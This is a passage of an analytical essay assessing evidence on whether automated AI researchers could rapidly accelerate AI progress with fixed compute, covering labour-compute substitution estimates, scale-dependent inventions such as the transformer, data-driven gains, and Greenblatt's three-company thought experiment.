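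The frontier version gives an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more near-frontier experiments. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff would keep speeding up, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

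The two versions produce opposite results from the same purchases because the price falls in one and rises in the other. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. In the raw-compute version, computing was getting cheaper, so they seem to have been replacing people with chips. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the frontier version, the companies therefore spent more on experiments even as these became more expensive, so they seem to have been unable to do without them.

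The data are weak. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They also guessed which chips each company used in each year. The biggest problem is that the companies did not publish how much compute they used for research. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

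Later estimates are very different. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite one in which experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The estimates of σ would not change if the true ratio differed from the earlier figure by the same factor everywhere, but both could be wrong if that factor varied over time.

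The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the frontier version. Research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, except through the constant for learning from smaller runs. The calculation already adjusts for training compute, so only headcount is left to vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore measures whether companies training at a similar scale employed fewer people when people were relatively expensive. They did not, but this is very indirect evidence about whether researchers can replace experiments.

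The raw-compute version is also open to some doubt. Whitfill and Wu observe that if it were correct, adjusting for training compute should not have changed the result. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but the raw-compute estimate falls to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated differently. This corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and, with α at 0.5, a ceiling of roughly 300.

That one result is inside Davidson's preferred range, which is 0.83 to 1 when expressed as σ, but neither main estimate is. With the larger margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report, the 95% intervals are about 1.3 to 3.9 for the raw-compute version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the frontier version. These intervals are rough because the data cover only four companies. Still, anyone who believes in a mild bottleneck is choosing a value between two estimates that disagree, and neither supports it much.

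### The question in 2026

Later work has clarified what people need to measure but has not measured it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and listed no other estimate of how well researchers can replace experimental compute. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left out experimental compute, but warned that it could be a strong complement to labour and hold back progress.

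In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on compute as mixed. The 22 authors, who include Davidson and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If so, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible, and more efficient algorithms would not help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for research and training by the same proportion.

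But Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and they might get better at it with more research. They might also turn to methods that need less computing power, or work out improvements without experiments.

An AI company could get much better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

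Managers' answers would help estimate α, but doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to reveal ρ. If α is 0.5, doubling them would make progress 1.41 times as fast when ρ is 0, 1.40 times when it is −0.2, and 1.38 times when it is −0.4. No manager could tell these apart, even though the speedup from adding researchers has no limit when ρ is 0 and always stays below six when ρ is −0.4. A hundredfold increase in AI labour would give clearly different speedups of 10, 6 and 3.9, so the experiment with AI labour seems much more promising than the survey.

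### What one early invention leaves open

An early-invention estimate has the same weakness as the managers' answers. At best, it would measure how much extra researchers would have helped at one point in history, given the computing power per researcher the field had then.

Suppose we knew that ten times as many researchers, using 2005 computers, would have doubled the pace of language modelling in 2005. That is far more information than the GPT-2 calculation provides, but we could still choose almost any ρ and find a value of α that fits, as the table shows.

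| ρ | α that fits the doubling | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 47 | none |
| 0 | 0.70 | 8.0 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.65 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| −0.4 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| −1 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 2.25 |

Every row matches the imagined history exactly. In each, the field was short of researchers, and a historian could fairly say that more people would have brought language models sooner. Yet a workforce a thousand times larger would speed up progress 47-fold in one row and little more than twofold in another.

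A longer record helps to estimate ρ only if the ratio of labour to compute changes. In their rough calculation for recent years, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both tripled each year. When both triple, the pace in the formula also triples, whatever the value of ρ. Even perfect measurements of progress over those years therefore could not show whether compute puts a hard ceiling on progress or researchers can easily substitute for it.

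Early-invention estimates also leave unclear what ratio of computing power to researchers they describe. In 2005, a language modeller with a desktop computer was limited by computing power, but would have been limited by ideas if given all of BlueGene/L. The thirteen-year delay assumes access to the supercomputer, so it describes a field with far more computing power per researcher than the real one had. Unless ρ is positive, it therefore overstates how useful extra researchers would have been in the real field.

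## Ideas whose value depends on the scale of computing

Estimates of how much earlier an idea could have been invented usually assume that it would have been about as useful then as it was when people found it. This seems wrong for the transformer. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so anyone who had thought of it when runs were small would have gained much less from it and might reasonably have abandoned it after testing.

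### Two lines on a graph

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. More training compute lowers the loss, but only towards a floor, because nobody's choice of words is completely predictable. The loss above this floor can be plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply the value by equal amounts. The results for one network design then fall close to a downward-sloping straight line.

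A better design gives another line. If the lines are parallel, the new design saves the same share of compute at every scale. For example, it might always need half as much as the old one to reach a given loss. If the new line is steeper, the lines cross. The new design is worse below the crossing point, but its advantage keeps growing as compute increases beyond it. An improvement that makes the line steeper is a *scale-dependent innovation*.

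Anson Ho and his co-authors effectively assumed parallel lines in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total saving in compute at 22,000-fold and tried to identify the inventions behind it.

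### The transformer against an older network

One study replaced parts of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. No single newer part reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of 4. The better optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.87, for example, and a newer way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

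The savings also overlapped. Four of the changes should together have saved a factor of 3.43, but when the researchers undid all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. Undoing one change at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Even with estimates from other studies, they could explain a saving of less than 100-fold, out of a total of 22,000-fold.

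They then compared designs at different sizes, training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million. The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the standard recurrent network before the transformer. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 26 times as much to reach a lower one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho places these two results at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

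Most later improvements showed a different pattern. The lines for a modern transformer and one with several parts from 2017 were almost parallel, as were those for the two optimisers.

We can fit a simple formula to the LSTM results. Between the two points, compute rises 30-fold and the transformer's advantage rises 4.1-fold. The exponent is therefore log 4.1 ÷ log 30, or about 0.42:

advantage ≈ (training compute ÷ 10¹³ FLOP)^0.42

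The advantage is only 2.6 at 10¹⁴ FLOP and disappears at about 10¹³. A later version of the paper raises the smaller of the two measured gains from 6.3 to 7.9, but its fitted lines also cross near 10¹³. The crossing point is still uncertain because the researchers fitted their lines only to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

### What the idea would have been worth earlier

If computing became 1.5 times cheaper each year until 2004, the price of IBM's supercomputer rack that year implies that a $15,000 computer in 1991 could have done about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in a month. By the formula above, a transformer trained for that month would have matched an LSTM trained with three to four times as much computing. The LSTM dates from 1997, so the alternative in 1991 would have been a simpler recurrent network, and the transformer's advantage over that could have been larger. But the advantage could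 also have been smaller, because the estimate assumes that everything else about the transformer already worked well.

A three- or fourfold advantage is easy to miss. When Gundlach and colleagues set up their LSTM, they found that it did much better without dropout, which earlier researchers had used because they had little training text. Removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Judging by the slope of the LSTM's line, that was worth about as much as an eightfold increase in compute. So someone who compared a new, badly tuned transformer with a well-tuned older network on a small computer could easily have picked the older one.

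This may help explain why Schmidhuber's group had the core calculation of attention in 1991 without transforming the field. There is also some direct evidence that older designs do better at small scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes.

The scale of computing is a much weaker explanation for 2005. At the same prices, $15,000 in 2004 would have bought about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a month, roughly the scale at which the larger of the two gains was measured. The transformer's advantage would have been around thirtyfold, which would have been hard to overlook if somebody had built one and had enough text to train it. From about then on, the missing idea, the lack of text and the lack of interest in language models must explain more of the wait.

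Other kinds of ideas can also have benefits that are hard to see at small scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any additional compute for a larger model and relatively little for more training text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the model and the text should grow in proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, Chinchilla scaling saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹ FLOP (about the size of GPT-2's training run) and by a factor of 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

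Researchers with small budgets had little reason to look for that mistake. But later researchers traced it partly to errors that careful people could have avoided, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. Better researchers might have found the right rule with small experiments, even though the rule only became valuable with large ones.

### How much of the progress depended on scale

For the years from 2017 to 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. It breaks down into three factors:

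| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer following Kaplan's advice | 846 |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla scaling | nearly 10 |
| Everything else | about 2.7 |

The first two account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold gain.

These figures assume that training runs grew as they did. According to Forethought's notes on the finding, the gain would have been only 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

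A steady rate of progress can therefore appear without any new ideas. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year with 4.2 times as much compute as the year before. Its efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, even though it is no more efficient than the previous year's transformer.

This matters for the argument from history because many forecasts attribute past software progress to research labour. If much of that progress came from running a few old ideas on bigger machines, those forecasts overstate researchers' contribution. Ho makes this point about most existing models of a software intelligence explosion. He also thinks software progress has been faster than the threefold annual rate many of them use, which would mean they understate researchers' contribution, but he thinks the overstatement is larger.

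### How far the result can be trusted

The largest problem is extrapolation. Ho notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the headline gains apply at around 10²³. The lines would have to stay straight over at least five more factors of ten. Nobody has checked this by training an LSTM at that scale, and today's largest runs are about a thousand times larger than that.

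Small errors in the slopes produce very large errors in the total over such a long extrapolation. In the later version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute, about half the 6,930-fold gain in the first version. When they change the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction but keep the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across this range, so that conclusion is much more reliable than any of the totals.

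The result also depends on which recurrent network the transformer is compared with. The researchers used an LSTM based on the best settings of 2017 and left out recurrent networks developed after 2018. This is a fair way to compare the transformer with what it replaced. But as Christiano argued against Gwern, people who badly needed a better recurrent network might have built one, and its line could have been steeper than the LSTM's.

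The list of scale-dependent ideas may also be too short. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each word, with a fixed factor of 2. Forethought cites two later studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and one that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain grew with scale. The two results are inconsistent, but both suggest that even more of the progress depended on larger runs.

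### Ideas that look useless on a small scale

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the same problem by looking at individual inventions. They called an invention compute-dependent if it helps a lot at large scale but helps little or even does harm at small scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent, with a saving of 20 to 50 times based on published translation results, along with mixture-of-experts networks, with a saving of 7 to 11 times. They classed layer normalisation and rotary embeddings (a way of representing word order) as compute-independent, with savings of about 1.7 times each.

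Henry Josephson, a member of the team, wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent inventions accounted for perhaps 99% of the total gain. The paper's estimates support a somewhat lower share of 86 to 89%, counted in the same way as the 91% above. Multiplied together, the compute-dependent inventions give a gain of about 670 to 3,900 times, and the others give about 3 times.

The team also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A score above 1 means the altered model reached a given loss with less training than the unaltered one.

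| Change | Expected to help | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | on a large scale | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer words) | on a large scale | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | on any scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | on any scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, plus FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | on any scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |

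The first two rows show the expected pattern, since both changes did real harm in the smaller model but were almost harmless in the larger one. The models were too small to show either change becoming useful. The inventions that were supposed to help equally at every size also lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, so their value seems to depend on scale too.

One of the scores seems to be wrong. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unaltered model, so it should have scored above 1 by the team's method. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful, which would strengthen the team's case.

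The team's choice of examples is a more serious weakness. According to Josephson, they picked inventions that kept appearing in families of well-known language models, because these seemed more likely to be real improvements. But developers keep the inventions that work in their largest models. An idea that doubled the efficiency of small models and did nothing for big ones would have disappeared from these families, and so from the sample.

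If an invention appeared only in the largest models, the team also took that as a sign that it was compute-dependent. They classed multi-query attention as compute-dependent mainly because it makes finished models cheaper to run, although it barely changes the cost of training. The study is good evidence that some important inventions need scale, but it can't show what share of all possible inventions do.

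### The computing used to develop published ideas

An idea that is useful only at a large scale might still take little compute to discover. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* provides the best figures on this. For each of the 36 innovations he studied, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison.

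Training the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around 4% of the compute used to train GPT-2. In November 2005, BlueGene/L running at 30% of its measured speed could have trained the transformer in less than a week, and a single $1.5 million rack would have needed about nine months. A rich laboratory could therefore have afforded the compute for the published experiments more than a decade earlier.

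Other ideas took little arithmetic to test but needed a lot of hardware. The test of ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, took almost no arithmetic but used machines with nearly 600 times the combined speed of the one used for the transformer. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible arithmetic, often because they do the same calculation more efficiently, which can be checked without training a whole model. A cap on hardware equal to eight H100 chips would have ruled out about half of the innovations.

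Barnett points out that his totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research that an idea built on, and most of the later work showing that it still helped in larger models. He also had no access to the unpublished innovations of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Discovery probably took much more compute than his figures indicate. But researchers with less compute could have run smaller tests and stopped hopeless ones sooner, so his figures may be higher than what each published experiment strictly required.

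His catalogue fits the idea that small experiments can suggest an invention, but large ones are needed to show its full value. If so, a larger research community in the past might have produced many more candidate inventions without knowing which to keep.

### How much came from better data

All these studies mainly cover the design and training of networks, but Ho thinks better training data produced most of the software progress. If progress was tenfold a year, as he guesses, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3. The two networks seem too similar for their designs to explain that increase.

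He relies heavily on Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to synthetic data, which AI models write for training other models. They also spend a great deal on this work. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue. In one early example, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

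That example makes progress look faster than it was, because the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Ho also notes that researchers in some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very rapid progress. He thinks data and scale both matter but isn't sure either is enough to explain the numbers.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author tested data and model design separately. They compared the effect of replacing GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, to the effect of replacing a 2019 collection of web pages with a much larger, better-filtered one from 2025. Changing the data made the bigger difference, though they warn against concluding that work on the models mattered much less.

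This is consistent with the LSTM experiments, which could not have detected a gain from better data because Gundlach and colleagues trained every network on the same web text and measured how well it predicted more text of the same kind. A history of network designs, including the debate over when people could have invented the transformer, therefore covers only part of what made language models better.

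Progress from data may depend less on scale. Ho suggests that automated researchers might be able to cause an intelligence explosion just by building better practice tasks for models. But writing good synthetic data usually requires a good model, which takes compute. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training text helped at small amounts of compute but stopped helping at large ones.

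Data could also be a bottleneck, because AI systems might need millions of examples of people doing each job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this and other obstacles and concludes that they would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

### Finding such ideas with a fixed stock of chips

With no new chips, automated researchers would have to recognise scale-dependent ideas without running many huge experiments, and find enough of them that are useful at the scale of computing they already have.

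The first problem may be manageable. Davidson replies that researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments, and the LSTM study is a good example. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, an older Nvidia model. They showed that the transformer improved faster with scale, which is reason enough to suspect that it would do better at large scale. But the researchers already knew which design to test, and they had good settings for it that other people had spent years working out.

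Josephson accepts that small experiments are useful but says that a leading company's small experiments may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. This supports his view that access to compute is a big advantage. It also means that a company whose hardware stopped growing today could still run experiments large enough to reveal many scale-dependent ideas.

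The second problem is harder. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then produce excellent algorithms that can't be used until bigger machines exist, as may have happened with attention after 1991.

Ho sees two ways around this. Researchers could find more ideas that, like the transformer, give large gains at today's scale, or many smaller ones that work at any scale. He suspects that both are difficult, because otherwise people would probably have found them already. But people have had little reason to focus on the smaller ideas while they could buy more chips every year. Barnett expects that a real shortage of compute would push researchers towards innovations that need less of it.

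An idea can also be more valuable if it is found late. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would save a factor of 3 today but a factor of 100 after several more years of growth in computing. If people have overlooked a few such ideas, a company that automated its research could make a very large jump on its existing chips. The advantage of each idea would then stop growing, because training runs would no longer be getting larger.

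## Whether estimates from the past carry over to automated researchers

Even if historians showed that ten times as many researchers would have found the transformer years sooner, their evidence would be about human researchers whose computers kept improving. To forecast what an automated company could do, we must also assume that research today responds to extra labour as it did then (step 4), and that it still responds when labour grows a hundredfold or more with the same chips (step 5).

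Greenblatt and Lifland test these assumptions without using history. They ask how much an AI company would lose if it had far less labour, and use the answer to estimate how much it would gain from far more.

### Three companies with the same computing power

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
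| Quality of staff | median of a leading AI company | typical of such a company after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they would experience one calendar year as 50 years. Companies with more time have proportionally fewer chips, so all three use the same total compute.

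SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and nobody better than today's median researcher. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would make progress at least ten times faster than SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's time, 50 times its staff and only top researchers. By symmetry, he expects AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Chan and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument, saying that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower.

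Greenblatt lists several reasons why the two steps might not be symmetric. Large groups waste more effort than small ones, which is why he makes SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller but AutomatedCorp's fifty times larger. People also need a while to get started, so a week is an awkwardly short time for them. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate, and adds that fifty years might likewise be more than fifty times as useful as one. He still expects the short week to hurt SlowCorp more than the extra years help AutomatedCorp. Losing all of the best researchers may also hurt a company more than raising everyone else to their level would help it.

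A commenter on the post raised another asymmetry. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and today's methods weren't designed for that ratio. If AI companies had always been so short of people, they would have automated the tuning of experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp as we imagine it therefore does badly partly because the change is sudden, whereas AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always been short of labour, but the commenter found it too hard to guess how well such a company would do.

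Greenblatt also considers an objection from economics. A sensible company spends on chips and salaries until an extra dollar on either helps equally, and from that balance, a large cut to one may hurt more than a large increase would help. A wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water, but would gain very little from a hundred times as much.

### The comparison in the formula

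The constant-elasticity formula, which sets a ceiling on progress at fixed compute when ρ is negative, can put numbers on the farmer's problem. Greenblatt's allowance for wasted effort amounts to raising headcount to the power 0.7 below NormalCorp's size and 0.3 above it. SlowCorp then has 50 × 5^0.7, or about 154 times, less effective labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 × 50^0.3, or about 162 times, more. These figures leave out the quality of the researchers. With total compute the same for all three companies and α at 0.5, the formula gives:

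| ρ | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 47 times |
| 0 | 12 times | 13 times |
| −0.2 | 23 times | 7 times |
| −0.4 | 37 times | 4 times |

The slowdown and the speedup are equal only when ρ is 0. When α is 0.5, they always multiply to about 160, the factor by which labour changes, so a larger slowdown goes with a smaller speedup. Someone who is sure that SlowCorp would make hardly any progress may be assuming that chips and researchers are poor substitutes, in which case AutomatedCorp's speedup would be disappointing too.

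A severe slowdown could also mean that labour counts for more than compute. With α at one third and ρ at 0, the two factors are 29 and 30. But if α is two thirds, which may be closer to compute's share of spending, and ρ is −0.2, SlowCorp is 10 times slower and AutomatedCorp only 3 times faster. With α at 0.5 and ρ at 0.07, SlowCorp is still 10 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is 16 times faster. So even if Greenblatt's guess about SlowCorp is exactly right, AutomatedCorp could be anywhere from 3 to 16 times faster.

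Better researchers would raise these speedups, but how much depends on what they are better at. Suppose ρ is −0.4. If they are only three times as productive at their own work, AutomatedCorp's speedup rises from 4.2 to 4.6. If they instead choose experiments so well that they learn 2.5 times as much from each chip, it rises to about 9, because the better choices make up for the shortage of chips.

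People give lower numbers when asked about the speedup directly. The five people interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* imagined 30 copies of each colleague thinking 30 times as fast. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, and their estimates of the speedup averaged about 5. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.3 for headcount, effective labour would rise 83-fold, and a speedup of 5 would fit a ρ of about −0.25. At that value, SlowCorp would be 26 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 6 times faster. Greenblatt could therefore be right about SlowCorp and the interviewees right about an automated company, and the only mistake would be inferring the automated company's speedup from SlowCorp's slowdown.

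### The slower aliens

Greenblatt's main reply to anyone who thinks labour is close to its limit is a thought experiment about aliens. They have as much computing power as we do but think fifty times more slowly, and their AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could make the same comparison of three companies, with their own as NormalCorp. Their move to AutomatedCorp would be much like our move from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, which we believe is a large improvement, so an alien who said that extra labour had almost stopped being useful would be wrong. Greenblatt argues we should guess that our own move to AutomatedCorp would also be a large improvement, unless we have a particular reason to think we are better placed than the aliens.

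He accepts that understanding in detail how labour and compute interact could provide such a reason, but he doubts anyone can work this out reliably without experiments that vary the amount of labour.

Davidson, replying to a similar argument from Greenblatt, suggested a simpler way to tell the two worlds apart. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, the aliens have more chips than they can write experiments for, so they would not ask for more, as our researchers constantly do. Our researchers may have reached the point where labour is still useful but will soon be much less so, and their demand for chips would be evidence of this.

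In the formula, this is a difference of degree. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, 1% more compute speeds up our research by 0.5%. For aliens who are fifty times slower, it would speed up research by only 0.17%, and a sensible alien company would spend about a sixth of its budget on chips. Our AI companies seem to spend well over half of theirs on chips. This is fairly good evidence that we are not in the aliens' position, but it doesn't show how quickly the benefit of extra labour diminishes from here.

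Davidson also sees a weakness in his reply. More chips would probably still help the aliens, because they could search automatically through network designs or run every experiment at full size. Similarly, evolution produced brains by trial and error with almost no thought. He thinks the example of the aliens is probably the strongest argument against a bottleneck in large experiments, but not a decisive one, since a sceptic could accept that extra compute would be useless to the aliens.

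### Seven orders of magnitude

Greenblatt replies that AI research has no equivalent of the narrow range of water within which the wheat farmer gets a good crop. Research compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between AlexNet in 2012 and 2025, and if a modest imbalance could make one input useless, that should have happened along the way. He adds that companies cannot buy much faster or better people at any price, so the present quality of labour isn't a carefully chosen optimum.

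The formula shows how strong this argument is. Greenblatt guesses elsewhere that effective labour grew only about a hundredfold over the same period. If α is 0.5 today and ρ is −0.4, then in 2012, with 10⁷ times less compute and 100 times less labour, compute would have been so scarce that ten times as much labour would have sped up research by only 1.5%. Sensible companies would have spent 99% of their research budgets on compute in 2012 and would spend only half today, but compute's share of spending has grown.

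Suppose instead that labour and compute mattered equally in 2012, as they might have if more researchers could have found that period's ideas sooner. With the same ρ, compute has since become so plentiful that labour is almost the only limit, and AutomatedCorp would be about 138 times as fast as NormalCorp. This result is hard to reconcile with companies' continued demand for chips, though a proponent could welcome it. Neither starting point gives a plausible result with a ρ of −0.4, so either ρ is closer to zero or raw compute is the wrong thing to count.

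Davidson called the argument "pretty compelling" against the simple formula, and it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if one uses that formula. But he thinks the argument is much weaker if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because training runs grew along with compute, so the number of such experiments a company can run has not changed by orders of magnitude.

Davidson also guesses that effective labour grew about tenfold over the past decade. If the number of large experiments stayed the same and ρ is −0.4, the gain from 1% more labour fell from 0.72% to 0.5%. Extra researchers would have become less useful but still helped substantially, and companies would have had to spend more and more on compute to keep running the same number of large experiments. He finds this roughly realistic. The history of compute is therefore strong evidence against a low ceiling set by the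 total number of chips, but only weak evidence against one set by the number of large experiments.

The seven orders of magnitude also don't show how easily chips replace people, because falling prices would have led companies to buy more chips per researcher even if chips were fairly poor substitutes for researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to account for prices, but their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers.

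In the comments on the three-company post, Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could get around a shortage of large experiments by aiming for a smaller final training run, of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and running many experiments close to that size. He estimates that the final run would then use about 1,000 times less compute, a loss equivalent to a little more than four years of algorithmic progress. A company moving twenty times as fast would make up that loss in about two and a half months.

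Davidson calls the strategy plausible but doubts that small models can teach researchers everything. He asks whether anyone could have developed reasoning models, or the method of training on people's ratings of a model's answers, by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2. Models that small may be too weak to show that such methods work.

### More chips per researcher, but no new ones

The growth in compute per researcher supports expecting a large speedup. Greenblatt guesses that the number of people working on frontier AI grew by three or four orders of magnitude after 2012. Total compute grew much faster, so on his guess compute per researcher grew roughly a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If researchers were short of ideas in 2012, when each had far less compute, extra researchers should be more useful now. An estimate of how much they would have helped then would be too low for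 today, unless the compute needed for a useful experiment has grown just as much.

This ratio is now rising more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, chips per employee rise by 10 to 65% a year.

Automation would then bring the ratio of computing to researchers' work back to somewhere near its 2012 value. NormalCorp has 2,500 chip-years of computing for each year of a researcher's work, but AutomatedCorp has only one, a 2,500-fold drop from today's level. The field made rapid progress in 2012, so AutomatedCorp would not necessarily be working under unfamiliar conditions. But researchers at that time could expect ever larger computers, whereas the inference assumes that AutomatedCorp's hardware stays fixed.

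The forecast speed-up is smaller if hardware is fixed. In the arrival model, faster researchers benefit from each new machine as it appears, and scale-dependent innovations become more valuable as training runs grow. A company with no new chips gets neither benefit. It also loses the progress that came from growing compute but was counted as the result of research labour.

Chan and colleagues warn that this inflates estimates of the returns to research (*r*), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress can keep accelerating after full automation only if *r* is above 1. The central estimates they use for three areas of AI research average about 1.4. If more than 28% of the measured rate of progress came from growing compute, *r* at fixed compute would be below 1. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency would have doubled every 13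 months rather than every 7 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A correction of that size would reduce *r* to about 0.75.

The correction is rough because the estimates of *r* come from other measures of progress and their 90% intervals already run from about 0.4 to 3.2. Chan and colleagues also say *r* could be higher than estimated, because most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and because a few brilliant researchers might achieve things that a huge number of mediocre ones never could.

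Better algorithms can also increase the number of useful experiments a company can run on a fixed number of chips. Greenblatt imagines that by the time AutomatedCorp exists, better algorithms let it train a model about as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s. If running its AI staff took a fifth of its 10 million chips, the rest could train 80,000 such models every week. These models would be small by the company's standards, so their value depends on how much it can learn from experiments well below the frontier.

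### A more crowded search

There would also be far more researchers than ever before. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do as much research as a person does in a day. If expert AI researchers cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten.

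With so many researchers, several would often have the same idea. A commenter on the three-company post suggests that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. Greenblatt answers that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and better. He says that even with a harsher-than-usual penalty for working in parallel, having 50 times as many researchers would help about as much as making each one five times faster, a small gain compared with their 50-fold speed.

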